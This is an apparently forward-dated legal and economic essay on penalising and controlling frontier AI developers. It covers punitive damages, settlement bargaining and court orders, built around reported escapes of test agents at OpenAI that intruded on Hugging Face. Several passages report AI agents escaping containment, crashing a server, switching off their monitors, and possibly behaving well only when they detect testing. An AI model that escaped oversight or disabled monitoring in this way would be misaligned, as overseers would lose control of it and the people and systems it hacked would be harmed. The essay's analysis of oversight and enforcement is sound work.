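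Trout acknowledges that insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays, that insurers in other fields have underpriced risks to win customers or settled for box-checking, and that insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes from which to set a premium. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. Even if the insurer is good, he doubts that ability to pay is the main problem. He thinks the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not act differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

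### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another way to collect damages before a catastrophe. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have been disastrous, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. American law usually requires victims to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, but Weil would remove that requirement in these cases.

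Let $K$ be the harm from a catastrophe that the developer could never pay, $q$ the chance of that catastrophe, and $r$ the chance of a near miss that ends up in court. The punitive damages in each near miss should be

$$D = \frac{q \times K}{r}.$$

Suppose a type of test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could pay for, so the expected harm is $10 million per test. If one test in a hundred leads to a near miss with $10 million of ordinary damage, the court should add $1 billion to the compensation. Across all tests, the developer then pays for the full risk it creates.

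The US Supreme Court has made awards of this size hard to defend. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio here is 100. A plaintiff could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the scheme could have done much more harm. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and many near misses will be honest mistakes.

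Estimating $q$ is harder still. If an expert persuades the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, the award rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, and nobody has a record of past catastrophes to check the figure against. The scheme also depends on near misses happening before catastrophes and having the same causes. A developer could respond by preventing the small break-ins that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger.

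Another drawback is that a company facing a billion-dollar award might not tell victims who had not noticed the harm, so a legislature that adopted Weil's idea would need to add a discount for self-reporting. It could also collect the money as a civil penalty, so that a lightly harmed company would not receive a billion dollars for a disaster that never happened.

### Making executives pay

A fine on OpenAI falls on its shareholders, who may have had no say in how it tests its models. Florida has therefore sued Sam Altman as well. The state alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, Fox Business reports. The complaint calls his conduct "reckless and willful", according to IBTimes Australia. The injunction Florida requested in September would bind both him and the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

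Personal liability makes most sense when the company cannot discipline the person who decides. OpenAI can dismiss an engineer who ignores a safety rule, but few people there can discipline its chief executive. A case that names him also forces him to defend the decision personally. An executive who expects that may want a written safety assessment before approving a launch.

American courts generally hold a company's officers liable only for wrongs in which they took part. Some public-safety statutes also cover officers who did not take part. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. He was fined $250. Florida's claims do not rest on that kind of statute, so the state will probably need evidence that Altman made or approved the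 decisions it complains of.

Even if a penalty falls on an executive, the company may end up paying it. OpenAI's corporate entities are incorporated in Delaware, where a company can generally reimburse an officer who acted in good faith and can buy insurance for its officers. Personal liability could also discourage executives and others from reading warnings, since having read one could make them defendants. A regulator would do better to pursue whoever had the power to delay a launch than the safety staff who wrote down their doubts.

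### When a penalty is too large

Developers can reasonably object to penalties that exceed the harm a developer caused, even after adjusting for the chance of detection, because such penalties may lead them to drop work that would have done more good than harm. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that moderate liability costs were associated with more research by American manufacturers, and very high costs with less. Moderate liability gives a company a reason to invent a safer product, but beyond some point it is cheaper to leave the market.

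After lawsuits over jaw implants, DuPont and other large chemical companies stopped supplying materials for permanent implants around 1990, because the sales were tiny compared with the possible legal costs. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that innovation in the affected implants then fell sharply. A large AI developer could likewise refuse to give hospitals or independent security researchers access to its models if that work earned little and exposed it to a billion-dollar claim.

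The penalties in the frontier statutes are currently too small to make a developer abandon a profitable model, since they amount to 13 minutes' revenue. The total could still become excessive if several regulators penalise the same harm. Each state can fairly seek penalties for harm to its own residents, but the Hugging Face intrusion harmed the same few organisations however many regulators pursue it. If California, the FTC and the Commission each set a penalty equal to the full harm divided by the chance of detection, OpenAI would pay three times the right amount for that incident. Later courts can avoid this by taking earlier penalties into account.

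Excessive penalties may threaten safety testing more than any other work. When their models escaped, OpenAI and Anthropic were both measuring how well the models could hack. A developer that never ran such tests would have had no such incident to report. A court can protect this work by tying the penalty to how badly the developer contained the test. Suppose two developers run the same hacking test, and both models get out through a flaw nobody knew about. The developer whose staff watched the logs and stopped the agents within minutes should pay little beyond compensation, while the one that let them run for two and a half days should pay the multiplied sum.

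## Deciding whether to litigate or settle

Regulators settle most of their cases before a court sets any penalty. A settlement saves both sides the expense of a trial and the risk of losing, but it leaves the law unclear and can keep the facts private. Both drawbacks are serious with frontier AI, because courts have barely begun to decide what developers owe the public and because outsiders know little about what happens inside the companies.

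### What a case costs

*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that state attorneys general started investigating Meta over harm to teenagers after newspaper reports in 2021, sued in 2023 and reached trial in August 2026. Appeals can take even longer. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the dispute lasted until 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that Intel did not owe the fine.

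Experts and document production make litigation expensive. Kentucky, which helped try the Meta case, signed a $903,231 contract with one firm to advise and testify on penalties and other financial remedies in its social media cases, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. An AI case would also need experts on how a careful laboratory contains its models. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study of 57 large cases by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the research organisation RAND, found that producing electronic documents cost a median of $1.8 million per case, and that about 73 percent of the money went on reviewing them. AI can now do much of that review, but an AI laboratory's logs are far larger than a company's email archive was in 2012.

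Salaries usually cost a regulator more than experts or documents. Suppose twenty lawyers and investigators work on a case for three years at $200,000 each a year. Their salaries come to $12 million, and another $3 million for experts and documents brings the total to $15 million. The regulator also loses the other work those twenty people would have done. A case of that size would occupy more than half of the AI Office's compliance staff.

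The FTC's fiscal 2024 budget was about $426 million, which also had to cover mergers and ordinary fraud. OpenAI now takes in that much in four days. California's Department of Justice had a larger budget, about $1.3 billion in 2024–25, but much of that pays for policing, crime laboratories and criminal appeals. Nebraska, one of the states suing OpenAI, has far less. Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* reports that its attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said his entire office would fit into a corner of one floor.

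Legal fees matter less to a large developer than to a small one. At $1,000 an hour, $20 million pays for about ten lawyers working full-time for a year. A large developer may worry more about its chief executive testifying in public. Meta settled in the second week of its trial, before Mark Zuckerberg had taken the stand. Character.AI, a smaller company, blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal expenses, along with the price of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

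### Private lawyers paid by results

States can make up for small budgets by hiring private law firms for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the firms recover. Iowa pays its outside lawyers in its case against Meta only if they recover something, according to the state Attorney General's contract. Bloomberg Law found that the firm Edelson typically charges states 20 percent.

Texas hired two firms to sue Meta over facial recognition. According to PYMNTS, each could receive 11 percent of the recovery or four times its hourly fees, at up to $945 an hour, whichever was less. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024, and one of the firms, Keller Postman, billed $97 million, The Texas Tribune reported.

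Business groups dislike public bodies paying outside lawyers by results. In *Privatizing Public Enforcement*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, Nash, Smoyer and colleagues (2020) object that a government lawyer with a personal stake in a case is no longer neutral. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), which arose from the lead paint litigation, the California Supreme Court allowed such payment in nuisance cases, provided that government lawyers keep control of the case, including the decision to settle.

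That control matters because a firm may want to settle when the state would do as well at trial. Scarcella, a Reuters journalist, obtained New Mexico's contract with the firm Motley Rice for its child safety case against Meta. The fee falls in steps from 20 percent of the first $50 million to 5 percent of anything above $250 million, so the firm could earn $67.1 million from the state's $942 million award.

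On those terms, a $250 million settlement would earn the firm about $32.5 million and a $500 million judgment about $45 million. Suppose the state has an even chance of winning $500 million at trial and otherwise gets nothing. The state would recover $250 million on average either way, but the firm's expected fee from a trial is only $22.5 million, and the firm would have to pay for the trial as well.

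Contingency fees also draw lawyers towards cases with large penalties. A 20 percent fee on SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $200,000. That would not pay for a serious investigation, so California would probably have to fund such a case itself.

### Sharing a case among states

States can share the cost of litigation by forming a coalition. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried the Meta case for a group of 29 states, according to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). If 29 states split a $15 million bill evenly, each would pay about $520,000.

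Earlier settlements have paid for some of the states' joint work. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also put $50 million into a fund run through the National Association of Attorneys General to help states enforce the deal and their tobacco laws. The association supplied bankruptcy lawyers when a coalition of attorneys general intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy case in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). But a state that contributes little to a case may still share in the settlement, so a few offices tend to do most of the work.

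A company will often pay more to settle with everyone at once. When Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors offered up to $26 billion in 2021 to end opioid claims, the amount they would pay rose with the number of states and local governments that joined.

OpenAI could make a similar offer. If each of the ten state lawsuits against it cost $20 million to defend, the company would spend $200 million on lawyers before paying any penalty. But ten attorneys general would have to agree on terms, and their cases differ. California's concerns escaped agents, while Arizona's is mostly about how ChatGPT treats its users. Florida may also be hard to persuade. It and New Mexico were the only states that did not sign the Meta settlement, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

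### The settlement range

Suppose a developer would have to pay $200 million if it lost at trial, and both sides put the regulator's chance of winning at 50 percent. A trial would cost the regulator $15 million and the developer $20 million, and each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in America. The regulator then expects to net $85 million from a trial ($100 million minus its costs), and the developer expects to lose $120 million ($100 million plus its costs). Any settlement between $85 million and $120 million is therefore better for both sides than a trial.

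In general, let $w$ be the regulator's chance of winning, $J$ the judgment, $c_r$ the regulator's trial costs and $c_d$ the developer's. Both sides prefer a settlement of $X$ to a trial when

$$wJ - c_r \le X \le wJ + c_d.$$

The width of this range equals the two sides' combined costs, here $35 million. Where they settle within the range depends on bargaining. A developer that can wait years for a verdict will push the settlement towards $85 million, especially if the attorney general faces an election.

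Disagreement about the odds can eliminate the range. If the regulator thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, it wants at least $115 million. If the developer thinks the regulator's chance is only 40 percent, it will pay no more than $100 million, so they go to trial. With $w_r$ and $w_d$ for the two sides' estimates, a settlement is possible only if

$$(w_r - w_d)J \le c_r + c_d.$$

In this example, the two sides can settle if their estimates differ by no more than 17.5 percentage points. With $2 billion at stake and the same trial costs, a difference of two points would prevent a settlement. Honest disagreements of that size are likely in AI cases, since no court has yet decided whether an escaped agent is a public nuisance.

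### When only the developer knows how strong the case is

A developer may also know better than the regulator how likely it is to win in court. Its lawyers have read its employees' messages and know whether anyone ignored a warning. Lucian Bebchuk, an economist and law professor, analysed this situation in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (1984).

Suppose the judgment is still $200 million and trial costs are the same, but half of developers are culpable and know they have an 80 percent chance of losing at trial. The other half were careful and know they have a 20 percent chance of losing. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so it makes every developer the same take-it-or-leave-it offer. A culpable developer expects a trial to cost it $160 million in damages and $20 million in legal costs, so it will pay up to $180 million to settle. A careful developer expects $40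 million in damages and $20 million in legal costs, so it will pay up to $60 million.

| What the regulator does | Culpable developer | Careful developer | Regulator's average recovery after its costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to settle for $60 million | Settles for $60 million | Settles for $60 million | $60 million |
| Offers to settle for $180 million | Settles for $180 million | Goes to trial | $102.5 million |
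| Learns which developer is which, then makes each a separate offer | Settles for $180 million | Settles for $60 million | $120 million |

The $60 million offer settles every case, but a culpable developer pays $100 million less than the damages it would expect at trial. With the $180 million offer, culpable developers settle and careful developers go to trial, where the regulator recovers an average of $25 million from each after costs. Averaging the two amounts gives $102.5 million per case. A regulator that wanted only money would choose the higher offer whenever more than about 23 percent of developers were culpable.

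The higher offer also deters carelessness better. If every case settles for $60 million, careful and careless developers pay the same amount, so the regulator collects money without giving developers a reason to take care. The higher offer costs a careless developer $180 million and a careful one $60 million on average.

With better information, the regulator could settle with the two kinds of developer for different amounts, without a trial. In the example, this is worth $17.5 million per case, the difference between $120 million and $102.5 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much on subpoenas and investigation before making an offer. The Associated Press reported that California says it still does not know the full extent of OpenAI's violations, so settling before pre-trial discovery would be risky for the state.

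The threat of a trial also has to be credible. If only careful developers refuse the $180 million offer, the regulator expects to win one in five of the cases it takes to trial, so each trial has an expected value of $40 million before costs. That justifies a trial costing $15 million. If a trial cost $45 million, the regulator would do better to drop the case, and a culpable developer that knew this would refuse the offer too. Barry Nalebuff analysed this problem in *Credible Pretrial Negotiation* (1987). Contingency fees and coalitions make a state's threat more credible because the state pays only a small part of the cost of a trial.

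### What the public gains or loses from a trial

A regulator should also consider how its decision affects people outside the case. In *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive to Use the Legal System* (1997), Shavell argued that private parties sue and settle without counting the effects on everyone else, such as changes in how other companies behave. A regulator that considers only the money it will collect also ignores these effects.

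One such effect is weaker deterrence, because settling can make a violation cheaper for the defendant, as Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld pointed out in *The Deterrent Effects of Settlements and Trials* (1988). In the 50 percent example, a trial costs the developer $120 million on average, while a settlement in the middle of the range costs $102.5 million. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, settling lowers the expected cost of a violation from $12 million to $10.25 million, which no longer deters a developer that would gain $11 million from it. But settling also frees staff for other cases. If those staff raised the chance of detection from 10 to 12 percent, the expected cost would rise to $12.3 million, slightly more than if every case had gone to trial.

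A ruling also affects the regulator's later cases against other developers. Suppose a win would add $100 million to the value of those cases and a loss would subtract $40 million. At even odds, this raises the expected value of a trial by $30 million, so the minimum settlement the regulator should accept rises from $85 million to $115 million. If a loss would instead subtract $160 million, the minimum falls to $55 million. A first case under a new legal theory could fit either example, which is a reason to start with a strong case.

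Developers think about precedent too. Marc Galanter described in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) how organisations that are often in court settle cases likely to set a bad precedent for them and fight the ones they expect to win. If OpenAI thought the states' evidence about children was strong and California's nuisance theory was weak, it could settle with the other states and fight California. Courts would then mostly rule on the cases that developers wanted decided.

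Trials also make facts public. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that young users had harmful experiences much more often than the company publicly admitted, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was questioned about a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break. Only 1.8 percent of teens used it, according to an internal document described in The National Law Review. Meta denied the states' allegations throughout. By settling during the trial, the states got some of the evidence on record without risking a verdict.

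Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years and to change its apps. Equal instalments would be $1.7 billion a year, about three days of its 2025 revenue. According to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026), Meta could have owed up to $1.4 trillion after a trial. That is about 70 percent of the company's market value, and a court would almost certainly have ordered far less.

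New Mexico's case against Meta shows how much a state can win by refusing to settle. Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) reports that six other states settled for a total of $459.2 million over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data for political advertising. New Mexico went to trial alone. A jury found in September that Meta had committed more than 43 million violations, and Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay $25 billion. Earlier in the year, he had said that states "roll the dice" when they go to trial, according to Larson, Mekelburg and Fearn's *Meta's $25 bn penalty marks a massive win*. Meta had asked him to award no more than $3.45 billion, which is still more than seven times the six states' combined settlement. The company says it will win on appeal.

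In 2019 Oklahoma settled with two opioid makers, Purdue and Teva, for a total of $355 million and took Johnson & Johnson to trial. It won $465 million at trial but lost all of it on appeal. The appeal ruling also gave every later nuisance defendant, including OpenAI, a precedent to cite.

### Settlements over AI so far

The best-known AI settlements are private. In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death and four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not made public. Google had previously denied any role in designing Character.AI's technology (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*).

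The families had good reasons to settle. Litigation about their children's deaths and illnesses would have taken years, and they could have lost. In a joint statement with Character.AI, their lawyers said the families would keep campaigning for safer AI. But other parents and regulators did not learn what the companies paid, and the settlement ended the Garcia case before an appeals court could decide whether a chatbot is a product.

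Garcia's decision to sue publicly had already helped regulators. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If the company had paid her privately before she filed, the states might have started later or not at all. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act tries to limit this kind of secrecy by voiding agreements that conceal a public hazard, though an agreement that keeps only the settlement amount secret may not violate it.

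When Character.AI went bankrupt in October, CNA still described the five families' settlements as preliminary. If the company had not paid by then, the families would have to claim their money alongside its other creditors, but Google could still pay any share it had agreed to.

The states had also been negotiating with Character.AI but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy, according to the court notice quoted by Bot Mutiny. The states' lawyer told the bankruptcy judge that talks were continuing. States can get better terms by holding out against a company as rich as Meta, but Character.AI was running out of money, so each month of talks left less for them to collect.

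The FTC has settled mainly with small companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. Air AI, which sold AI tools and business opportunities to entrepreneurs, accepted an $18 million judgment to settle charges that it had made false promises about earnings and refunds, according to the FTC's *Air AI and its Owners will be Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities*. But the company and its owners could not pay, so the agency suspended most of the judgment and will collect $50,000. Such settlements usually make the full sum due if the defendants have lied about their finances.

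The FTC lost little by settling with Air AI, because a trial could not have produced money the company did not have. The FTC also got a ban on selling business opportunities. The case offers little guidance on bargaining with OpenAI or Google, which can afford both a trial and any likely penalty.

No frontier developer has publicly settled a regulator's case over the safety of its AI models. Meta's $17 billion settlement concerned social media, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California and Delaware concerned its corporate restructuring. The first settlement over a dangerous model will probably become the starting point for later negotiations, so a regulator that accepts a low sum could weaken its own position and that of its successors.

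### Settling without an admission

Companies usually insist on settling without admitting wrongdoing. The best-known dispute over this practice began in October 2011, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Citigroup of misleading investors about a $1 billion fund of mortgage-linked assets. The SEC alleged that the bank had helped choose the assets and then bet against them. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

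Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve Citigroup's settlement. He wrote that without an admission or a trial, he had no proven facts from which to judge whether it was fair, and that the public had an interest in knowing the truth about the financial markets. He also thought that the sum was trivial for a bank of Citigroup's size and that the settlement would not help investors who wanted to sue, because it established no facts.

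The SEC replied that a trial would use up staff it needed for other cases and might end in defeat. Settling would also let it collect the money sooner, and it feared that more companies would fight if they had to admit wrongdoing. In 2014 a federal appeals court sided with the SEC, holding that a judge should check that a settlement is fair, reasonable and not against the public interest, but may not require the agency to establish the truth of its allegations first.

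The SEC risked losing at trial. It had also sued Brian Stoker, a Citigroup manager who worked on the deal, and in 2012 a jury cleared him. The jurors added a note urging the agency to keep investigating the financial industry. Rakoff's criticism had some effect, and in 2013 the SEC began to demand admissions in a few serious cases.

Admissions are expensive because plaintiffs in other cases can use them. A defeat at trial can have a similar effect, even without an admission. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let shareholders rely on findings that the SEC had won against their company. OpenAI faces ten state lawsuits as well as private ones. Suppose an admission to California would raise the other nine states' chances of winning by 10 percentage points, with $200 million at stake in each case. The admission would cost OpenAI $180 million on average, so the company would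 pay up to that much extra to avoid it.

A regulator that wants money quickly therefore has a reason to give up the admission. European cartel law, by contrast, requires a company that settles with the Commission to acknowledge its part in the cartel, in return for 10 percent off its fine. A 10 percent discount on a $200 million penalty would save OpenAI only $20 million, too little to make up for the cost of an admission in the other nine cases.

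California could instead ask for a detailed statement of facts that leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. US prosecutors often require such a statement when they agree not to prosecute a company. OpenAI has already published a long account of the Hugging Face intrusion, so it would give up little by describing that incident again. Admitting its other losses of control would be harder for OpenAI and more useful to the public.

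## Writing orders that change conduct and checking compliance

A judgment or settlement can set rules for a developer's future conduct as well as require it to pay money. In the United States, these rules are called an injunction when a judge imposes them and a consent order when the company agrees to them with a regulator. California wants both money and changed conduct from OpenAI, and the conduct terms probably matter more. The penalty might be only about $200,000, depending on how the court counts violations, while an order about testing could affect every model OpenAI builds.

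### Why regulators want changed conduct

An order makes it more expensive for a developer to pay a small fine and go on behaving as before. Under California's unfair competition law, a company that intentionally breaks an injunction owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach is a separate violation. The maximum for one continuing breach is only about $2.2 million a year, but the judge can also punish the company for contempt. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each breach of an order. In both cases the regulator only has to prove that the company broke the order, which is much easier than proving carelessness.

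An order can also secure information that a regulator would otherwise struggle to get. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its test logs every month, the two sides would have less to argue about.

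Before issuing an injunction, a court needs some reason to expect the conduct to recur, and OpenAI can say that it has already changed. The Los Angeles Times reported that after the intrusion, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and more spending on stopping misbehaviour quickly. In *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a company does not escape a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct, but that the government must show a real danger of repetition. The number of earlier incidents helps California show that danger. An order would be useful even if OpenAI already does everything in it, because a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when a rival gets ahead.

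An order has the drawback of binding only one developer, which leaves its four main rivals free to test as they like. OpenAI made a similar point in its public response to Florida's request for an injunction, WLRN reported.

### What an outsider can check

If a judge orders a developer to test dangerous models only in sealed environments, an engineer working for the regulator can check compliance by running a harmless program inside the environment that tries to reach an outside server. But OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, so an environment that passes this test could still fail to contain a more capable model. The engineer would have to repeat the test with each new model.

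An outsider can check in two steps whether a developer monitors its agents. The first is to compare the list of test runs with the monitor's records to see whether the monitor was on. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the company's 2025 restructuring. The second is to stage escapes at random times and count how many the monitor catches. A monitor that catches 90 percent of escapes would catch all of 30 staged ones only about 4 percent of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). However, a scripted drill does not reproduce a model that tries to switch the monitor off, which OpenAI said in October its internal agents had managed to do.

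Anyone can see whether an outside review took place, but its quality depends on what the reviewers were free to examine. The order should therefore list the questions the reviewers must answer and require them to send their answers directly to the regulator.

Testers can check limits on minors' use by opening accounts with a stated age of 13. They cannot easily count the children who lie about their age, and stricter age checks mean asking adults for identity documents too.

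Compliance with an order to delete a model is hard to verify. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo storage company, of misleading users about face recognition and ordered it to delete the models it had trained on their photos. A developer can show an inspector an empty folder, but model weights fit on a few hard drives, and the inspector cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. The regulator therefore relies on a sworn statement and on employees who might report a false one.

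Restrictions on developing new models are hard to enforce because regulators cannot see models a company uses only internally. But training a frontier model takes many chips running for weeks, so a monitor could compare the hours the chips ran with the work the developer declared. Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would check that these matched the developer's account of the training run. No regulator has such a system yet.

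Withdrawal from a market is the easiest term of an order to check, because an official only has to try the product, but it has no effect on a model that was never on sale. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month until it had made changes.

The easiest orders to verify tend to be narrow. In April 2026, California judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked for about three weeks because his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI's records would show whether it complied, though they might not reveal whether he had opened another account.

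### The orders that states want against OpenAI

California's lawsuit would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). These terms closely match the alleged harm, and an outsider could check compliance with most of them. The difficulty will be specifying the details, such as whether "secure" means no internet connection or only a monitored one.

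Florida's September motion goes much further. It would temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval". As described by WLRN, the terms don't specify the third party or a minimum model size, so they could cover a model as small as a spam filter. Florida also wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. A tester could count the follow-up questions in a thousand conversations, but the court would first have to decide whether a question like "Would you like an example?" prolongs a conversation or helps the user.

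Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October, bringing the number of states suing the company to at least eleven. It wants a court-approved independent evaluator to clear each new model before Texans can use it, according to Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*. It also wants verified age checks and parental consent, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. Texas's evaluator is better than Florida's unnamed third party because the judge would know who was responsible for the approval. The requirement is also easier to defend than an order about what OpenAI builds in San Francisco, because it covers only releases in Texas.

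The eight states that sued on 14 October want to restrict models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News (2026).

| State | Main term on AI development | Who would judge compliance | Would it have covered the Hugging Face test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Secure test environments and monitoring | The court | Yes |
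| Florida | No new models without outside safeguards and approval | An unnamed third party | Probably, if "developing" includes testing |
| Texas | No release to Texans without clearance | A court-approved evaluator | No, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype |
| Eight states | No self-improving models unless aligned with human values | Unclear | Only if the prototype counts as self-improving |

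### Could a court enforce "aligned with human values"?

A company can face contempt for breaking an injunction, so American courts require the order to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonably designed" data security programme. The order did not specify what the programme had to contain, so a judge asked to enforce it would have had to invent the standard.

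"Human values" is vaguer than "reasonable". People disagree about euthanasia, so a model's answer about it will match some people's values and conflict with others'. AI researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean roughly that a model tries to do what its developer or user intends. That definition would be easier to litigate, but no accepted test establishes whether a model meets it, and a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested.

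"Self-improving" could mean a model that rewrites its own weights, or one that writes code engineers use to train its successor. The broader meaning would cover a lot of ordinary programming. "Ensure" is the most demanding word because it requires certainty. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI could not honestly promise certainty, so the requirement would work as a ban. If the states want a ban, an explicit one that defines the banned models would be easier to enforce. The complaints may define these words more closely than the news reports do.

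A court could supervise a more modest rule, such as one forbidding OpenAI to let a model change the code or data used to train its successor unless a named employee approves and records the change. A monitor could sample the records. The rule would not guarantee that the successor had good values, and it would fail if it covered too many changes. An employee who spent one minute on each of 5,000 changes would need 83 hours, and would soon start approving them without review. The rule would therefore have to cover only major changes and define them.

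### The 2025 agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it planned to end that control, but it dropped the plan after a review by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and left the nonprofit in control.

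The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted commitments from OpenAI in return for not objecting to this version of its recapitalization. Delaware's Kathy Jennings listed hers in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which notes that she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California and OpenAI signed a six-page contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

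Under the memorandum's main safety term, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' profits when they decide a question of safety or security and consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee gets an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. It can demand precautions and halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI also promised to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, but almost any measure would satisfy that promise.

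To check compliance, California gets an annual public report on progress towards the mission, quarterly meetings with senior company staff and meetings with nonprofit directors twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings. It must also give 21 days' notice of changes such as a sale of control or a move out of California. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review those changes. The memorandum gives the nonprofit access to OpenAI's models, but it does not expressly entitle the state to that access, or to incident reports or test logs. It also sets no penalty for a breach.

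An attorney general can therefore verify who sits on which board, but not whether a director considered profit. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring were divided. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

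The agreement did keep the nonprofit in charge, at least on paper, and some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. But the committee had held its powers since September 2024, so it might have done the same without the agreement.

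The agreement did not prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. On 27 June 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The memorandum covers such safety decisions, since it gives the committee oversight of development as well as deployment. But the committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help oversee the company.

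Signing the memorandum also did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit, because each side kept its rights in any other litigation. California sued both the company and the nonprofit in November, and the main press accounts mention no claim for breach of the memorandum. Such a claim would be hard to prove. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition had already asked Bonta to review, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, whether the company was keeping its commitments. The state later needed subpoenas, which also suggests that it learned too little from the quarterly meetings, though neither side appears to have published what they discussed.

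### Facebook's broken order

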